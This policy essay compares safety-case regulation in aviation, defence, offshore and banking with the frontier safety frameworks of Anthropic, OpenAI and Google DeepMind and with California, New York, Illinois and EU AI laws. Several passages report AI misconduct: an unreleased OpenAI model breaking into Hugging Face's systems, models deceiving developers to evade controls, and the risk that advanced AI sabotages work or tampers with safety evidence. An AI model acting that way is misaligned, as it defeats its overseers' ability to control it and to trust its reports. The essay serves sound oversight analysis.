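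Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic", because the company assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test. It later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far in one activation, and some of the FAA officials reviewing the aircraft did not know about the change.

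Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX.

The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but its staff did not clearly understand what they were approving. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread among different groups, which made the system's full effect hard to see. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

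### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe, in a compartment with no fire suppression system.

The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case shared responsibility for checking it with others. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and finished it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

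The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, which a training firm reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at all three organisations. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

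Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case seemed like paperwork. The engineers who maintained the aircraft might have disagreed, but Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that they had no part in writing the case and few knew it existed. He also complained that audits of military safety cases looked at process and neglected substance. When Lord Cullen investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, a witness told him that railway auditors likewise followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

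Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident, and recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Britain's military still uses safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual for writing them, *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

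### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the Nimrod's problem is built into the method. In 2011 she argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is, and may not try hard to break it. The regulator then reads an argument for that conclusion and may adopt the same mindset. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also objects that industries have adopted safety cases with little evidence that they work.

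Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Some practitioners doubt that safety cases are more prone to confirmation bias than the alternatives. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers to whom the FAA delegates certification did not suffer from it "in spades". He implied that they did not, and that safety-case assessors need not either. After the 737 MAX, it is easier to believe that both groups do. A message to the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, compares the two systems more directly. Its writer had seen companies present the same argument for the same equipment under both, and had noticed no systematic bias among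 the safety-case assessors.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, are more sympathetic to Leveson, although all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only after a system is finished, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They think safety cases should be compared with the alternatives, since every way of improving safety costs money and few have good evidence behind them.

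Even if Leveson is right about the bias, a regulator may be able to counteract it by raising its own objections, as Britain's offshore and nuclear regulators do. Nobody at the ministry or QinetiQ did this properly for the Nimrod. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a safety case can fail when nobody reviews it seriously, but weaker evidence about safety cases that do get a serious review.

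### Evidence of success

No British offshore platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since operators began writing safety cases. Delegated certification also has a good record in some respects. No passenger on a major US airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018, and most of the aircraft had been certified under some version of that system. But equipment, training and weather forecasting improved too, and nobody knows how many people would have died under different rules.

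Habli and colleagues found little better evidence in the research on safety cases. A 2017 study for NASA reported that many practitioners thought safety cases worked, but it relied on earlier literature and interviews. Accounts of successful projects, such as one about the Channel Tunnel, amounted to "little more than detailed anecdotes". Similarly, Bennear and Coglianese knew of no study that had systematically compared the costs and benefits of ordinary performance standards with those of prescriptive rules for the same problem.

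They found better evidence for pollution taxes and tradable permits, which put a price on each unit of pollution. Research has generally confirmed that these reduce pollution more cheaply than holding every firm to the same limit. In the American acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990, a power plant could install a scrubber, burn cleaner coal or buy permits from another plant. Sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants roughly halved between 1990 and 2008. Although plants had great freedom in how they cut pollution, they had very little choice in how to prove it because the law required monitors that measured their emissions continuously.

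The failures are also an unrepresentative sample, because officials investigate a crash for years, while a safety case that prevents one attracts no attention. These examples therefore can't show how often self-designed evidence misleads. They are more useful for identifying what must be in place for such evidence to work.

### Five conditions

1. **Someone other than the firm sets the goal.** Behn and colleagues could calculate a shortfall in capital only because regulators had decided how much capital a given risk required. If each bank had chosen that as well, it could have lowered the requirement openly and shown perfect compliance. An outside goal can still be too narrow, as with the air bags and the leaky houses, but at least the firm cannot adjust it to fit its results.

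2. **People can observe outcomes in time to correct errors.** Suppose a bank expects 1.8 per cent of its borrowers to default and the true rate is 2.5 per cent. Among 10,000 independent borrowers it expects 180 defaults and sees about 250. Chance alone would typically move the count by only about 13, so the error is plain within a year. Among 100 borrowers it would be invisible. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years without such a fire, which told its owners much less than they thought. Someone also has to act on what they observe. The German banks' estimates were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012, and the FAA had a warning after the first MAX crash.

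3. **Firms and judges share standards of evidence.** A judge can spot an optimistic estimate more easily if there is something to compare it with. Plosser and Santos found less bias in estimates for publicly traded companies, and Behn and colleagues found less underestimation for the few German borrowers with outside credit ratings. But a shared standard should not consist of a single test that the firm can prepare for. West Virginia's engineers caught Volkswagen because they measured the same gas under conditions its software did not recognise as a test.

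4. **A competent judge can refuse.** Volkswagen confessed when regulators withheld approval for its new cars. The FAA had the same power over Boeing but did not understand MCAS well enough to use it, and the Nimrod team had the reports but did not read them properly. Even diligent judges can have too much to read. Many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, according to Behn and colleagues. It may also matter who chooses and pays the judge, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests.

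5. **Penalties outweigh the gain from cheating.** If a firm gains *G* by cheating and has a probability *p* of getting caught, a penalty *F* makes cheating unprofitable on average only when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. With a one in twenty chance of detection, the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain. Volkswagen's fraud eventually cost it more than €30 billion, but its engineers had little reason to expect that anyone would test the cars on the road. In the acid rain programme, the monitors made detection very likely, so a fine of $2,000 per excess ton was enough when permits cost a few hundred dollars or less. Banks had less to fear, since Plosser and Santos note that there was no specified penalty for a model that performed badly.

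Penalties do little about honest mistakes. Most of the people who signed off the Nimrod believed it was safe, and the threat of a larger fine would have helped only if it had made them read the reports.

Few industries fully meet all five conditions, but strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. Nuclear regulators have few accidents to learn from, but they have shared engineering standards and the power to refuse approval. Bank supervisors could count defaults every year but had trouble judging the banks' models, and they eventually limited how much capital banks could save by using them.

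## Who decides whether a safety argument is good enough inside AI companies?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company leaders or internal committees decide whether a safety argument is good enough. All three describe the procedure in their published frontier safety frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | The board, on a proposal from executives | The company, with its Safety Advisory Group | The company |
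| Chooses the evidence | Staff experts | Staff | Staff |
| Judges the evidence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides | Internal councils |
| Can refuse | The same two people; sometimes also the board and a trust | Leadership; for large training runs, any one of several senior reviewers | Internal councils |

These frameworks are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI address their legal duties in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published one for California's and the EU's requirements.

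### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The first version, from 2023, relied on tests that the company specified in advance. Anthropic dropped these in October 2024, reasoning that its most accurate tests changed too often and that a fixed test might miss new dangers. Staff then had to make a case that a model was still far enough from a capability threshold. Version 3.0 took a similar approach to safeguards in February 2026. Earlier versions listed the controls for each level of capability, but the new policy calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained.

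One threshold covers AI that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model crosses it should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the company's products or steal the model. The argument would probably need evidence that users can't easily get around the safeguards. This requirement is closer to a performance standard than a list of required measures, and nobody can measure the outcome directly. Anthropic offers no test for distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones, and acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

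Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's most important promise, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The policy therefore has one column for what the whole industry should do and another for what Anthropic plans to do by itself.

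Anthropic's commitments for itself sometimes differ a lot from its recommendations for the industry. For example, one threshold covers AI that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. It commits itself only to protections at least as strong as those it already uses for the lower weapons threshold, extended to more kinds of use. An offshore operator could not tell its regulator that it plans to build a weaker fire wall than it thinks platforms in general need.

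Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. In both cases Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it expects to often lack the information to tell.

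### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering its public models and some it uses only internally. Staff experts assess the risks and write the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

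Anthropic's executives usually make the decision and then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead only when it depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In these cases it makes sense to require agreement from people with less to gain from the release, because a company can use a competitor's carelessness to justify almost any release.

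Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and they can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Until July the policy promised the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but they now get a version with a few passages removed. About once a year, an outside body checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Haddon-Cave complained of the same limitation in audits of military safety cases.

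In mid-August 2026 Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which had just slowed its own training. Axios also noted that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, which may have made a long pause unusually expensive. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the company's assessment was adequate, with the exception for marginal risk.

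### When Anthropic must ask an outsider

Anthropic has to get an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the company has removed so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The executives, the board or the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The "highly capable" condition is harder to meet, and the company alone decides whether a model has met it.

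A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. This happens if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year (3-fold from more computing and 3-fold from greater efficiency), it grows 81-fold in a doubled year.

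Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Since July, the policy has clearly counted the threshold as crossed only if AI progress accelerates overall. Suppose progress would have slowed to a third of its usual pace if humans had done all the research, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. The threshold would not be crossed, even though the tools made progress three times as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that AI could do a very large share of the company's research without making an external review compulsory.

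The company had already found the threshold hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) says it decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but that this decision required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

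The trust can fill some of the gap. Since April it has been able to request an external review of any risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs its approval. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the whole report except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but executives have normally approved the report already, and Anthropic can go ahead whatever the reviewers conclude. The company has also invited reviews that its policy did not require, including some by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

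In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments set up such a system.

### Changing the rules after falling short

A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them after breaking them. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests with the safety margin the policy required to give warning well before a model became dangerous.

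Anthropic disclosed all this voluntarily and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed the policy, extending the three-month interval to six months because the short deadline had encouraged rushed work, and replacing the fixed safety margin with informal estimates because nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably. Both changes may well have been improvements. Regulated firms sometimes find a rule impractical too, but an airline that wants to use a different method has to persuade its aviation authority first.

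The current policy relies even more on this kind of self-assessment. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments" but goals "against which we will openly grade our progress". In April it announced that it had achieved two of them. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

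### OpenAI's advisers and executives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves decisions to the company's leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from across the company. The group reviews whether safeguards are good enough. It also approves OpenAI's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

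A British nuclear operator that rejects its safety committee's advice must explain its decision to the regulator, whereas under OpenAI's framework such a disagreement goes no further than the board.

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds in each area of risk. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, so the company itself writes the specification that allows development to resume.

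### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply this rule in the summer of 2026. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in another unreleased model, Astra. It then treated Astra as possibly Critical without waiting for proof, which put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe.

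OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also moved risky work into more isolated computer systems and extended its automatic monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitored. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence about how its models behaved.

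The hold ended on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted the large run under its new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level. The company had announced less than four weeks before the release that it could not rule out that level.

OpenAI delayed valuable research and used a lot of computing power on monitoring, but it did not stop all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued in systems that met the new security requirements. Whether this satisfied the framework's instruction to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and only OpenAI could decide that. OpenAI might have been right to restart when it did, and an outside regulator with the same evidence might have agreed, but OpenAI did not need anyone else's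 agreement.

### A dissent report and several vetoes

In August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In late September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for large training runs. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can yet match the rigour of those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

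The guidelines improve on the 2025 framework in one respect, by requiring someone to argue against the training team's safety argument. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another employee looks for flaws in the team's written argument and produces a "dissent report" with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run.

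The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias by giving one person the job of finding defeaters. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than taking a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. Under majority rule they stop the run half the time, but if each has a veto, they stop it seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5³). Reviewers at the same company are less independent because they read the same documents and share an employer, so they may all miss the same flaw or feel the same pressure to keep up with a competitor.

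The procedure also depends on employees who feel free to object. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say that their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, and it does not show that OpenAI punished anyone for criticising a safety argument. Even so, an employee asked to write a dissent report may reasonably wonder how far they can disagree without risking their job.

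The researchers also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. The September guidelines would let auditors see enough to check whether a safety argument is valid, but OpenAI's leaders hold the vetoes.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case for them. The company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. In 2025 it also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such models may be dangerous even if no customer uses them.

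It is less clear which body decides at Google DeepMind. The company tests models for early warnings that they are approaching a critical level. If a model triggers a warning, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response plan, according to the company procedure quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies. These are bodies "such as" Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council, so outsiders cannot tell in advance whether one council or all three will have to agree. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, identifies two people responsible for the decision.

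As written, Google DeepMind's approach is the closest of the three to the British offshore system, because staff write a safety case and a separate body must accept it before release. But that body is part of the same company, which would earn the revenue from the release.

### Are these documents safety cases?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the usual engineering definition of a safety case to frontier AI, and requires the argument to be "defensible" as well as structured. All three work at the University of York, and Habli also co-wrote the review of safety cases discussed earlier. The AI companies' documents have some of the parts this definition requires.

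Anthropic's risk reports are real arguments. For each type of catastrophe, the company has to describe how it could happen, present its evidence, explain its safeguards and assess the risk that remains. It has also promised to look hard for evidence that its models are dangerous. But a risk report covers many models and uses at once, and its timing depends more on the calendar than on model releases. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, but it may release other new models without one. A British offshore platform, by contrast, needs its own safety case before it can start operating.

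The companies are vaguer still about what counts as acceptably safe. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. The British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable is also imprecise, but courts and regulators have spent decades working out what it means, and an operator cannot decide for itself that it has done enough. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce this and to remain more protective than the competitor.

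In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a stricter system in which outside auditors could make a company halt development until it had answered their objections. He expects even this to fail because, he argues, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling argument that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

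His criticism is weaker for models that are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because the developer can make an inability argument that reviewers can test. Anthropic expects its first arguments about sabotage by AI systems to rely heavily on such limits. Developers will not be able to use these arguments for long if models keep improving. Anthropic also warns that advanced AI might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the results. Unlike offshore inspectors, reviewers would then have to ask whether the system they were examining had tampered with the evidence.

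### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that had copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

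In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety overall and Google DeepMind a C. Its grades also covered matters outside the frameworks, such as current harms and information sharing.

Both assessments predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, which might raise some scores and lower others. For instance, Anthropic has since added regular risk reports but dropped its unconditional promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. The assessors also chose their own criteria and weights, so the exact percentages should not be taken too seriously. Such scores measure only what companies have written down. A company could score well for a detailed framework and then apply it leniently to its own models, and someone who read only the framework couldn't tell.

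## What do AI laws require developers to prove, and to whom?

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union requires developers to justify the risks they accept. None of the three state laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Even in the EU, the developer initially decides how much risk is acceptable.

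### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the act's text.

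Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and managing the risks of using its models internally. The law does not specify the thresholds or safeguards. A company that seldom uses outside assessors could probably comply by describing that policy accurately.

SB 53 defines the catastrophic risk that developers must consider as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition sets no maximum probability for such an incident. One developer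 could accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and both could comply as long as they followed their own frameworks.

SB 53 is therefore mostly management-based regulation, like the rules for American meat plants. But government inspectors can find a meat plant's safety plan inadequate, and SB 53 does not assign anyone to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough. A developer breaks the law if its framework omits one of the ten subjects, but probably not if it covers all ten with weak commitments.

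A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Some of the required contents are specific and easy to check, such as the release date and supported languages. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish the report on the day of the release, so nobody outside the company has to read it before then.

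The state receives some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office does not have to judge whether the assessment is right, and it cannot stop a release.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A break-in like the one by OpenAI's model at Hugging Face, if it caused no injuries and less than $1 billion of damage, would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. British offshore operators have to report even gas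 leaks that hurt nobody, and engineers learned from those reports how often valves fail. California will collect much less evidence of this kind about AI.

### Who has to prove what in court

Under SB 53, the burden of proof falls mainly on the state. The Attorney General has to bring a civil case and show that a developer failed to publish a required document, failed to report an incident, made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or broke its own framework. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The "legitimate self-delusion" that worried the workshop participant in 2002 might count as good faith, so a court would have to decide whether the developer's optimism was reasonable.

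SB 53 expressly puts a heavy burden of proof on developers in one situation, when an employee who works on catastrophic risk sues over retaliation. If the employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with journalists or outside researchers, which other laws might protect.

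The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if the state detected every breach, a fine of that size would by itself deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Fines could add up if a developer committed several violations at once, and a court finding that it had broken its safety promises might cost it more in lost customers than in fines, but a court can make that finding only if somebody notices the breach.

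### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, called for a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 largely follows. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

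This resembles Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based regulation, except that Singer and colleagues expect the arrangement to change as the state learns. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as the computing threshold. That threshold may need updating because a model trained more efficiently, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, could be just as dangerous.

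But legislators may find the evidence hard to use. Researchers could check the German banks' estimates because every bank was estimating the same thing. AI developers choose different thresholds and tests, and may publish only summaries. A legislator could read ten such reports and learn a lot about how companies describe their work, but rather little about which model is most dangerous.

SB 53 also provides little verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce the law. The law's text supports this criticism, since it provides for no regular inspections or audits and gives the state no right to test a model. A developer must keep unredacted copies of its published documents for five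 years, which would help an investigation once one had begun.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the matter, including one each to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office. The report discloses this, and its argument for trusting companies does not depend on who made it. But the argument supports SB 53 only to the extent that somebody verifies the companies' claims.

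### What New York and Illinois add

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares state bills and concludes that the most demanding failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its computing threshold.

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects, so the state might have a stronger case against a developer whose framework is vague. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

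*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. This is perhaps the most important difference between New York's law and California's SB 53. The office might eventually specify what a detailed framework must contain, whereas California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

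A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The required contents are mainly the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office can ask for the statement to include more, but the law does not require it to assess whether a model is safe. The developers share the cost of running the office, just as offshore operators pay for their regulator's work.

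Illinois has a similar filing requirement and also requires an independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The fines match New York's. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, requires the developer to hire an auditor each year. The auditor must have experience using specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and leave any notes there. The auditor then reports whether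 the developer "substantially complied" with the law and assesses its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish the report with any permitted redactions.

The law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so an auditor should notice if a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the framework included only weak tests and the developer ran them all, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The developer also selects and pays the auditor, and neither the auditor nor the state can use a bad report to block a release.

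### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Neither the Act nor SB 53 sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, but the Act requires developers to mitigate the risk, while SB 53 requires them to publish a plan and follow it.

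Most developers show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code works much like EASA's acceptable means of compliance for airlines, but it leaves far more to the company. An airline can look up what to put in a first-aid kit, while an AI developer can look up only the questions its framework has to answer.

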